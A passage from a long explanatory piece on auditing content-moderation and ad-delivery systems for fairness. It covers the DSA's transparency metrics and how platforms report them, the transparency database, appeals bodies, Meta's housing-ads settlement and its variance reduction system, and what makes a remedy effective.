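Other researchers need the test data to repeat the audit, but a company can train its model on the published examples and pass the next test without becoming fairer. The auditor could publish a random half of the test set and keep the other half private, publishing only a digital fingerprint of the private half to prove later that nobody had altered it. If the classifier then improves much more on the public half than on the private one, the company has probably tuned it to the published examples. Real people's posts need more care than invented sentences, because publishing them can expose the people who wrote them.

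Article 42(5) of the DSA lets a very large platform cut passages from its published risk assessments and yearly audits if they might reveal confidential information, create serious security weaknesses, undermine public security or harm users. The platform must send the full version to the Commission and its national regulator, with its reasons for each cut. A platform could plausibly justify removing a threshold that spammers would exploit, but it would have more trouble justifying the removal of a gap in error rates between two groups. Article 42(5) doesn't apply to outside audits or to the figures on automated moderation required in platforms' transparency reports.

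### What the law requires on automated moderation

Article 15 of the DSA requires online services to publish transparency reports. The reports must describe the services' automated moderation, its purposes and safeguards, and give indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. Article 42 requires very large platforms to break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language and to report every six months.

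At first, each platform chose its own format. Some figures in Facebook's report for early 2025 also covered other Meta services, because Meta couldn't always separate them, according to Meta's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) replaced these formats with a common template. The first reports to use it covered July to December 2025 and were due by the end of February 2026.

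The template asks for three figures on automated moderation:

- **Accuracy** is normally the share of all decisions, including decisions to leave a post alone, that were correct.
- **Precision** is the share of removals that were correct.
- **Recall** is the share of violating content that the system caught, or 100% minus the false negative rate.

The regulation names these figures without giving formulas. It also calls for all three "for automatically removed content", which makes little sense for recall, because a platform can't work out what it missed by looking only at what it removed. Platforms explain their methods in a text field of up to 5,000 characters. The false positive rate, usually the best measure for complaints about wrongful removal, is only an optional example of what they can include there.

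The same field is the closest the template comes to a fairness audit. Platforms are supposed to use it to describe how error indicators vary between groups such as "demographic categories", but only "where possible". A platform that doesn't know its users' race or religion can easily say that this comparison isn't possible.

The language figures also have gaps. Each item counts towards the language of the violation, so a German video with illegal English subtitles counts as English. If the violation is only in the images, the item doesn't count towards any language. The breakdown covers only the EU's 24 official languages, so it leaves out Arabic and Russian, which many people in the EU post in.

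### How platforms fill in the figures

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first set of figures from the platforms' own files.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 24 languages |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 24 languages |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | Unclear |
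| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | None |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | By country |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | By country |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 7 languages |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | By country |

LinkedIn's entry is unclear because the study says in one place that LinkedIn reported 22 languages and in another that it reported by country. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of content and used countries as a substitute. Country figures are an acceptable substitute for Hungarian, but they can't show how a platform treats Hungarian speakers in Romania.

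Facebook's accuracy of 100% and recall of 52% can both be true because almost all posts follow the rules, which makes accuracy nearly useless as a measure. Suppose 1,000 of a million posts break the rules, and the system catches 520 of them and wrongly removes 22 other posts. It has made 502 mistakes in a million decisions, so its accuracy is 99.95%, which rounds to 100%, even though it missed almost half of the violations.

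TikTok seems to have calculated accuracy differently, leaving out all the permitted posts that its system correctly left alone. If 1,000 posts break the rules and automation removes 938 of them, a precision of 97.6% implies about 23 wrongful removals. Dividing 938 by 1,023, the total of rule-breaking posts and wrongful removals, gives 91.7%, almost exactly the 91.8% that TikTok reported. If TikTok did calculate accuracy this way, its figure and Facebook's 100% measure different things and don't show that Facebook's system is better.

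Taken literally, YouTube's recall means its automation caught 15 of every 10,000 violating items. But YouTube reported a recall of 99.96% for ads, so the low figure is more likely due to a difference in definitions than to a very poor classifier.

High precision can also reflect which decisions a company automates. According to its *DSA Transparency Report*, X sends some of its models' flags to human reviewers and acts automatically on others, depending on each model's past accuracy. If a platform automates only its easiest decisions, its automated removals will look very precise, regardless of how well it handles the harder cases.

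Precision figures depend on which removals they cover. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* gives worldwide precision as over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram, compared with 96% and 97% in the EU template. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because the worldwide ones cover all removals and a slightly different period. But someone who read only the EU report could think that about 3% of Instagram's removals were mistakes, when the worldwide figure was up to 13%.

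Meta also said that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all the content people produced. That sounds much better than one removal in ten, although both figures count the same mistakes. The share of removals is a better guide to how likely a particular removal is to be wrong.

Comparisons over time are also risky because the methods change. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, the company is starting to use AI to help measure how much violating content is on its platforms. A later rise or fall in that figure might come from the change in method.

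### What TikTok's 97.6% can hide

TikTok said it removed about 112 million pieces of content in the EU between July and December 2025. According to Social Media Today, it also said that automated systems handled 93.8% of violating content without human review and that 97.6% of automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". Both percentages match the precision and recall figures in TikTok's file.

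If the 93.8% applies to all 112 million removals, TikTok's automated systems removed about 105 million items, and about 2.5 million of those removals were wrong. Now suppose one language made up 2% of the automated removals and had a precision of only 80%. The precision for all other content, x, would then be:

0.02 × 80% + 0.98 × x = 97.6%, so x = 97.96%

| Content | Automated removals | Wrongful removals | Precision |
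|---|---|---|---|
| The one language | 2.1 million | 420,000 | 80% |
| Everything else | 103 million | 2.1 million | 98% |
| Total | 105.1 million | 2.5 million | 97.6% |

One removal in five in that language would be a mistake, compared with about one in 49 elsewhere, yet the overall figure would still look excellent. There is no evidence that TikTok has such a language, but we can't rule one out from its published total. An 80% figure would stand out in a proper breakdown by language, so reporting by country instead is a serious defect.

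Precision also does not measure missed violations. At 97.6% precision, about 102.5 million of the automated removals would be correct. With that same precision, automation's recall would be 84% if it had missed another 20 million violating items, and 34% if it had missed 200 million.

TikTok's reported recall of 93.8% doesn't establish how much of the violating content it catches, because the figure is identical to the share of violating content that automation handled. TikTok probably divided automated removals by all removals. If so, violating videos that neither software nor people found don't count as misses, and a platform that ignored most hate speech in one language could still report high recall.

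An accuracy figure also depends on who checked the decisions. TikTok judged its automation by the outcomes of users' appeals in its *DSA Transparency Report September 2023* (2023). Suppose a platform wrongly removes 100 of 1,000 posts, and 20 of the 100 affected users appeal and win. Counting only successful appeals as errors gives 98% correct, when the real figure is 90%. By this measure, moderation would look most accurate for a group that rarely appeals. Rechecking a random sample of decisions avoids this problem.

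TikTok's figures are also hard to compare with its earlier ones. TikTok's *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report* gives an "accuracy rate" of 99.2% for the first half of 2025. The later figure is a precision of 97.6%, and the drop could reflect a new measure, worse moderation or both. TikTok's August 2025 announcement put total removals in that half-year at about 27.8 million. The later total of 112 million is higher partly because it includes comments, which TikTok counted for the first time, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*.

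### The database of moderation decisions

The DSA Transparency Database, which opened in September 2023, should allow outsiders to check these reports. Platforms must explain each removal or restriction to the affected user in a "statement of reasons" and submit an anonymised copy to the database. Trujillo and colleagues collected 630 million statements from the eight platforms for the second half of 2025.

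Since July 2025, the database and the reports have used the same categories, which should make it possible to find mismatches at scale, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). The mismatches turned out to be large. This table compares the number of actions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their own rules:

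| Platform | In the database | In the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

Different counting rules may explain part of this. Snapchat's database entries include 1.76 million actions that followed a notice of illegal content, while its report lists 2,961, so it probably classifies users' complaints differently in the two places. But it would be hard to explain all of X's missing 20.9 million actions that way. Nearly all of the roughly 218,000 statements X did submit are about "synthetic media", and X marked practically all of them as decisions made without automation on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible.

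The two sources also disagree about automation, which matters most when auditing a classifier. Facebook and Instagram report extensive automated moderation but have marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) had already described the same contradiction, so the common template didn't fix it. An auditor therefore can't use the database to compare fully automated decisions with human ones on Facebook.

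Some reports are also internally inconsistent. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) found totals in Instagram's reports that didn't match their subtotals. Auditors should note which version of a report they used, because platforms can publish corrected ones. Snap, which owns Snapchat, did so on 1 April 2026 with its *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026).

Even if the data in the database and the transparency reports were perfect, they wouldn't show how platforms treat people of different races or religions. A statement of reasons gives the rule, the type of content and the action taken, but not the post, and the database must exclude personal data, as *Record Sufficiency* (2026) notes. An auditor therefore can't infer a user's group from a name or dialect, see whom a post was about, or tell which groups' abuse reports the platform ignored. The transparency reports contain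 only totals, which auditors can't break down by race.

Language should be easier, but *Trading nuance for scale?* points out that platforms don't have to state the language of the content they moderated. Platforms also seldom fill in the optional details, according to *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026). The database is more useful for finding out how often and how quickly a platform says it acts, and for catching contradictions worth raising with the platform or a regulator.

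### Appeals as an outside check

Appeals provide a second opinion on individual decisions, which neither source does, but in internal appeals that opinion comes from the platform itself. Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally in the DSA's first two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

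Users can also go to an independent dispute body that a national regulator has certified. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, checks whether a decision followed the platform's own rules, taking human rights into account. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers about 10,300 decisions from April 2025 to March 2026. The centre saw the content in about 2,900 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them:

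| Platform | Overturned: content removed | Overturned: content left up | Overturned: reported hate speech left up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 55% | 55% | 61% |
| Instagram | 47% | 71% | 74% |
| TikTok | 49% | 63% | 83% |
| YouTube | No figure | 53% | 58% |

In the other 72% of the centre's decisions, the platform didn't send the content, so the centre decided for the user by default. Including these defaults would give an overturn rate of 88%, but most of those overturns would be due to missing content. Nearly all disputes over suspended accounts were decided by default, so the centre's figures are of little use for judging whether platforms wrongly ban some groups more than others.

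It is fair to question the centre's independence. It started with a grant from the trust that runs Meta's Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*, and Meta created and funded that board. But the results don't suggest favouritism, since Meta's Instagram had the highest overturn rate for content left up.

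TikTok's removals can have both a precision of 97.6% and a 49% overturn rate at the appeals centre, because appealed cases are not a random sample of decisions. People who are sure they broke no rule have more reason to appeal. Suppose TikTok removes a million posts, 24,000 of them wrongly. If users appeal to the centre over one in 1,000 of the wrongly removed posts and one in 40,000 of the others, the centre reviews about 24 of each. It would overturn half of the removals it reviewed, although 97.6% of all removals were correct.

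Other filters distort the sample further. Users have to know that the centre exists and fill in a form in one of seven languages. The centre doesn't handle some kinds of dispute, such as copyright. Platforms also limit which cases it can review, because they don't send it all the content.

Organised groups have an even larger effect. Three civil society organisations brought more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,100 reviewed cases about content left up. The centre sided with the Slovak group digiQ in 84% of its reviewed cases and with the Polish association NEVER AGAIN in 64%. digiQ may have picked clearer violations, so the gap doesn't show that platforms moderate Slovak worse than Polish. The same problem affects the comparison between TikTok and YouTube in the table.

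The individual decisions are still good evidence of particular failures. After a football match in March 2026, a non-profit submitted hundreds of racist Instagram posts, many comparing Black players to monkeys. The centre disagreed with Meta in all 20 cases it had reviewed by the time of its report. Those cases can't show what share of such abuse Instagram misses, or whether it misses more abuse of Black players than of others. An auditor could use them to choose what to test, then request a random sample of reported posts about players from several groups and have the same people judge them all.

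## What happens after a finding: remedies and their limits

A platform usually has no duty to fix the unfairness an audit finds. Even a legally required audit may change little, as X showed when it refused its auditor's recommendations. The most detailed remedy so far is Meta's 2022 settlement with the US government over housing ads, which set numerical targets that a court could enforce. Outsiders have tested whether the fix helped anyone.

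### Meta's housing-ads settlement

The settlement came nearly six years after ProPublica revealed that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude African Americans. A 2019 settlement with fair-housing groups had already restricted advertisers' targeting options and made Facebook modify a tool that finds people similar to an advertiser's customers. According to Imana and colleagues, a later audit found that the modified tool still produced skewed audiences.

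In June 2022 the Justice Department accused Meta of intentionally using protected characteristics in its algorithms and of running algorithms that affected groups unequally. Meta settled the same day without admitting wrongdoing. Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), it paid a $115,054 penalty, the legal maximum, and stopped using its similar-audience tool for housing ads. It also agreed to build a "variance reduction system" to make the audience that sees a housing ad more like the audience eligible to see it.

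The settlement counts impressions, meaning each time an ad appears on someone's screen. For each ad:

variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |group's share of the eligible audience − group's share of the ad's impressions|

Suppose the eligible audience is 50% men and 50% women, but 40% of the ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. Meta would have to move a tenth of the impressions from women to men to match the eligible audience. For race, Meta uses four categories (African American, Hispanic, white and other), which it estimates from surnames and addresses using BISG.

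The settlement measures the eligible audience by weighting each person by the number of ads of any kind they saw on Meta's platforms in the previous 30 days. Suppose an advertiser targets 100 men who each saw 1,000 ads that month and 100 women who each saw 1,500. Women make up 60% of the weighted audience, so an ad shown equally often to men and women would have a variance of 10%.

Meta had to keep the variance below 10% for a set share of housing ads, and below 5% for a smaller share. The Justice Department (2023) told the court that these required shares would rise in three stages. This table gives the first and last stages for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, and the results for May to August 2024 from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

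| Variance | Target by April 2023 | Target by December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 82.6% of ads | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, at most 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, at most 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta reduces the variance by changing bids. Once an ad is running, the system regularly measures who has seen it and raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for each new viewer. In the earlier example, an ad worth 2 cents when shown to a woman lost to a rival worth 2.5 cents. If the system multiplies the bid by 1.3, the ad is worth 2.6 cents and wins, but the advertiser may pay more for that impression because the ad had to beat a stronger rival. The model that chooses the adjustment uses a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest variance measurement, and doesn't receive anyone's sex or race. Advertisers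 can't see the adjustments or what they cost.

### What the paid reviewer could check

Guidehouse, a consulting firm, verified Meta's results every four months. Meta proposed and paid the firm, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly, but this is weak evidence that Meta's were right, because Guidehouse calculated its figures from totals that Meta had supplied for each ad. It had no records of individual users and ran no test ads.

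Besides repeating the arithmetic, Guidehouse created artificial data to test Meta's methods of sampling users and estimating race. In its June 2024 report, Guidehouse described a fault that had made some of Meta's samples too small in early January. It also found that Meta had left some housing ads out of the calculation because advertisers had also labelled them as job or credit ads. It concluded that neither problem changed the outcome. Meta sometimes passed only narrowly. Among ads with at least 300 impressions, 81.4% met the 10% test for race, and Meta needed 80.1%.

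The settlement let Guidehouse request more information and, if Meta refused, start a dispute that could go to court. But Guidehouse could demand only information it needed to verify the agreed targets, which didn't cover costs or the number of people who saw an ad.

Meta would have had to explain any missed target and propose a fix, but it would not have been fined automatically. After two misses in a row, either side could have started formal dispute talks.

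### Did the fix help anyone?

Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by running each ad twice, labelling only one copy as a housing ad. They assumed the label switched the system on. They used six ads that weren't for housing, including ones for a hair product, golf and universities, because Meta requires the label on housing ads. Each copy ran for a day on a budget of $20.

Across 36 pairs, the system reduced variance. By race, variance was above 10% in all 18 tests without the label and below 10% in all 18 with it. By sex, it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 tests without the label. The auditors could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of the labelled ads, which may make those ads look closer to the baseline than they were. Still, six very different ads reached similar audiences, which would be unlikely if the system had no effect.

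Along with the improvement, the labelled ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the average cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. The label may also change other parts of ad delivery, so the variance reduction system might not have caused the whole difference.

Some of the equality came from "levelling down", which means narrowing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. In four of six tests of the hair product ad, which normally went mostly to Black women, both groups saw less of the ad. If this happened with an ad for flats, the audience would be more balanced, but fewer Black people and fewer white people would learn about the flats.

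The settlement's terms allow other weak results:

- **Repeat views.** An ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero.
- **Large ads.** Every ad counts equally towards the target, whatever its size. In a sample of nearly 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% received 78.9% of all impressions. Meta could therefore meet the 81% target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected. Nobody has shown that it did so.
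- **Other groups.** Meta's *Expanding Our Work on Ads Fairness* (2022) said the new method would also consider age, but the targets cover only sex and race.

Meta volunteered to extend the system to job and credit ads, and repeated this plan in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023). The extension seems to have been weaker than the housing version. When the auditors labelled the hair product ad as housing, Black users received 43% to 44% of impressions. With a job or credit label, they received 55% to 60%, not much below the 60% to 65% they received without any label. The test used only one ad, but it gives little reason to assume that a voluntary version works as well as one with legal targets.

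Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler approach, dividing a $20 budget equally among four campaigns aimed at Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In most of 36 comparisons, this approach reached more people in each group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. Fairness therefore does not require the higher cost of Meta's system.

Splitting the budget equally by race doesn't guarantee equal audiences. The auditors knew people's race from voter records, but most advertisers don't have that information, and the settlement bars Meta from letting housing advertisers target by race. Meta would have to split the budgets itself, using estimates of people's race. This would use race more directly than adjusting bids does, so it could also lead to a lawsuit.

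In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, Ebadolahi (2025) used these results to propose minimum standards for future settlements. The standards include measuring the number of people reached, forbidding levelling down, covering large ads as well as small ones, and giving outside auditors the data they need. She also wants the system to cover education, insurance and health care ads. Most of these changes would be easy to write into a settlement, though a company would probably resist paying the extra cost.

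### After court oversight ended

The settlement and the court's power to enforce it were due to end on 27 June 2026. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced an extension or said whether Meta still uses the variance reduction system.

The rules that advertisers can see have mostly stayed in place. Farah and Jain (2026), in *Introducing Graph API v26.0 and Marketing API v26.0*, still treated housing, job and financial ads as special categories a month after the end date. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded only trivial edits to Meta's help page on these categories between 28 June and 1 August. Meta's *2026 Out-Of-Cycle Changes* (2026), which lists technical changes up to 5 November, doesn't mention any loosening of the limits on housing ads. But Meta could switch off the bid adjustments without changing any of these pages.

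The July notice also says that, unless the advertiser opts out, new housing ads with default targeting will use Advantage+ Audience, in which Meta's AI helps find the audience. An auditor would need to know how Meta defines the eligible audience for such ads. If the AI has already narrowed that audience, the people who see the ad could match it even though both groups are skewed.

There is also little public evidence about the last part of the settlement. The Justice Department's page about the lawsuit, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, lists five Guidehouse reports, the latest revised in December 2024. The department last updated the page in January 2025.

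Outsiders could find out whether the system still works by repeating the 36 paired tests, which would cost about $1,440 in ads. The auditors might have to redraw their regions, because Meta changed the market areas in its advertising reports in June 2026. Nobody appears to have published such a test since the settlement ended.

### When companies act without a court

Twitter removed a biased photo-cropping feature instead of repairing it. In September 2020, users noticed that the site's photo previews often seemed to crop out Black faces. Twitter said it had found no bias before launching the cropping model in 2018, but agreed to look again. In *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), Twitter researchers Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra gave the model pairs of photos and recorded which person it favoured. They found a 4% departure from equal treatment in favour of white people over Black people,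 and 8% in favour of women over men.

These gaps were smaller than many users had expected, but the researchers argued that people should be able to choose how to present themselves, and that equal cropping rates wouldn't give them that choice. In May 2021, Twitter began showing most photos uncropped in its phone apps. This was a good remedy because it removed the cause of the harm, and nobody had to agree on an acceptable gap. But a platform can't remove its hate speech classifier or feed ranking as easily as it can stop cropping photos.

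After its Oversight Board called for an independent review, Meta hired the consultancy BSR to examine its moderation during the May 2021 fighting in Israel and Palestine. BSR reported in September 2022 that Meta had over-moderated Arabic content more than Hebrew content, and had tended to under-moderate Hebrew content. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. BSR found no evidence of intentional bias, but concluded that Meta's actions had harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression.

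BSR made 21 recommendations. Meta promised to carry out ten and parts of four more, said it would study whether six were feasible, and rejected one. Meta built a Hebrew classifier, but in October 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that the company wasn't using it on Instagram comments because the classifier didn't have enough data to work properly.

The Journal also reported that after Hamas attacked Israel that month, Meta lowered its threshold for automatically hiding hostile comments from the Palestinian territories from 80% to 25% certainty that a comment broke the rules. Meta described such changes as temporary responses to a surge in harmful content. The surge may have justified catching more violations, but BSR had already warned about over-moderation of Palestinians.

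Human Rights Watch then collected 1,050 cases of removed or suppressed content about the conflict and judged that 1,049 involved peaceful support for Palestinians. It had asked users to send in examples, so these cases can't show how common wrongful removals were or whether they had become more frequent since 2021. Finding out would have required repeating BSR's comparison of Arabic and Hebrew with the same definitions and new data, because counting completed recommendations doesn't measure wrongful removals.

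### Does naming companies work?

The best evidence that publicly naming companies works comes from outside social media. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photo. All three made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini retested them in August 2018, along with products from two companies that the first audit hadn't named, and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

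| Product | Named in first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

Public naming probably helped, since all three companies the audit named released new versions within months. But Amazon and Kairos, which it did not name, had no earlier results on this test, so they may have improved too. The auditors also reused the same photos, so the products could have improved more on those photos than on others.

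The lesson for platforms is also limited because audits of them are harder to repeat. Anyone could send the same photos to the same product again and count the mistakes, but an outsider who finds that Instagram disables too many Black users' accounts can't easily redo the measurement. The company therefore has less reason to expect a second embarrassing result.

### Equality bodies in Europe

In Europe, complaints about Facebook's job ads have gone further than complaints about posts or feeds. Global Witness, a campaign group, ran job ads without targeting men or women and found that Facebook showed ads for mechanic jobs mostly to men and ads for preschool teaching jobs mostly to women. Women's rights groups then helped take the evidence to the Dutch and French equality bodies.

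In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had discriminated by sex in showing job ads to Dutch users. France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion that October, calling the practice indirect discrimination, and gave Meta three months to say what it would do. Meta disagreed with the French decision. It had earlier pointed out that it doesn't let advertisers target job ads by gender, but that restriction doesn't address how Meta itself delivers the ads.

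Under EU employment law, evidence that suggests discrimination can shift the burden of proof to the company, which then has to show that it didn't discriminate. An outside test can therefore be enough to make a platform explain a system that only it can inspect.

The decisions are not legally binding, however, and neither body can fine Meta, so the complainants would have to go to court to force a change. New EU rules, which member states had to put into national law by June 2026, should make that easier by giving equality bodies a role in court cases.

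### Why American creators lost

In 2019, a group of LGBTQ creators sued YouTube, claiming that it had restricted their videos and cut their advertising income because of their sexual orientation or gender identity. Black creators filed a similar suit in 2020. Federal courts in California dismissed both suits before either group could examine how YouTube's algorithms worked.

The First Amendment restrains the government, so it didn't help creators who sued a private company. It may even protect the platform. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court said that choosing and arranging other people's posts under a platform's own content rules can be protected speech. The Court did not decide whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to users' behaviour.

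Another obstacle is Section 230, a 1996 law that generally prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of other people's content. Courts often apply it to complaints about removing, restricting or demoting posts, and it blocked several of the LGBTQ creators' claims.

The Black creators also relied on a civil rights law that forbids racial discrimination in contracts, but that law requires proof of intent. In 2023, Judge Vince Chhabria accepted that an algorithm could discriminate by race, but found that a comparison of a few dozen videos didn't plausibly show that YouTube's algorithm had done so. He was right about the evidence, because the creators had picked the videos themselves and the videos differed in more than the creator's race. A better comparison would have required a random sample of moderation decisions, which the creators couldn't get unless the case went ahead.

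Lawsuits over ads have done better. US law specifically bans discrimination in housing, jobs and credit, and courts have sometimes treated ad tools as the platform's own conduct. In 2023, appeals courts let two such cases against Facebook continue, one about housing ads and one about insurance ads. In 2025, the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta in Washington, D.C. over for-profit college ads, relying on the paired-ad audit of education ads. That July, a judge refused to dismiss the case.

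The federal government is now less likely to bring another case like the 2022 one. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules that prohibit unequal effects even without proof of intent. Private groups can still sue over unequal effects in housing, because the Supreme Court allowed such claims in 2015.

### What the DSA has done so far

No DSA fine or binding commitment appears to have been based on discrimination. The fine against X and the binding commitments from AliExpress and TikTok concerned other subjects. In 2024, for example, TikTok withdrew a scheme that rewarded users for watching videos.

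Commitments could be a useful model for fairness cases. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform under investigation can offer specific changes, and the European Commission can make them binding and fine the platform if it breaks them. For example, the Commission could accept a promise to narrow the gap between error rates in two languages by a certain date. But it would first need to show a probable breach, and the DSA sets no maximum gap.

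Individual users can also sue. In 2024, an Amsterdam court ruled that X had broken the DSA by limiting the visibility of a user's account without properly explaining why. A duty to explain helps people discover that a platform has restricted them, but not whether it restricts people like them more often.

### Why findings stall

Companies often say that the auditor used the wrong measure. They may be right, and Facebook may have been right about its study of disabled Instagram accounts. But fairness measures conflict, so a company can almost always find another one that makes it look better. Meta (2023) sensibly wrote that approaches to fairness were still evolving, but that it couldn't wait for a consensus before acting. A company that objects to a measure should name a better one and publish the result.

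Another common reason for not adopting a remedy is that it would cost money, as with Meta's housing ads, or miss more abuse, as Facebook argued when it rejected much of its researchers' plan on hate speech. These reasons are sometimes fair, but they need numbers to support them. In the Romanian example, the classifier flagged 10,000 posts in three months. If a reviewer took a minute to check each post before removal, the work would take 167 hours, or about a third of one person's working time over that period, which a large platform could afford.

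The platform may also have changed its system by the time the audit appears. It can truthfully say that it has replaced the model, and the auditor may not have the money or access to test the new one. The rules can change too. Meta loosened its hate speech policy in January 2025, so a new comparison of Arabic and Hebrew moderation would partly measure the effects of that change.

Most of these problems are worse when nobody plans a second test. The company can announce that it has acted, journalists move on, and the original auditor has to find new funding to test the system again.

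### What a remedy needs

A remedy should have a target tied to the harm, a person responsible for meeting it, a deadline and an independent re-test. For the invented classifier that wrongly flags 0.305% of permitted Romanian posts and 0.153% of permitted German ones, it might look like this:

| Part | Too vague | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Target | "Improve accuracy in Romanian" | Reduce the Romanian false positive rate to 0.2% or less, without raising the German rate or missing more hate speech in either language |
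| Owner | "Our safety teams" | An executive who controls the classifier, its threshold and the budget for human review |
| Deadline | "Ongoing" | Six months, with a published progress report after three |
| Re-test | The platform's own figures | The original auditors repeat the test on new posts and can publish the result |

The target needs the condition on German because the platform could otherwise close the gap by levelling down, that is, by wrongly flagging twice as many German posts.

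A re-test with a sample of the original size would measure the gap to within about 0.03 percentage points, enough to tell a gap of 0.05 points from the original 0.15. But only about 15 of the 1,500 unflagged posts in each language would break the rules, too few to show whether the platform now misses more hate speech. The auditors should therefore also run the old and new classifiers on a larger set of posts that people have already judged to be hate speech.

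The agreement should specify what happens if the platform misses the target. For example, the platform could be required to have a human review every flagged Romanian post before removing it, until the platform meets the target. The platform should also pay for later tests through a fund it doesn't control. These tests should take place once a year and whenever the platform replaces the classifier.
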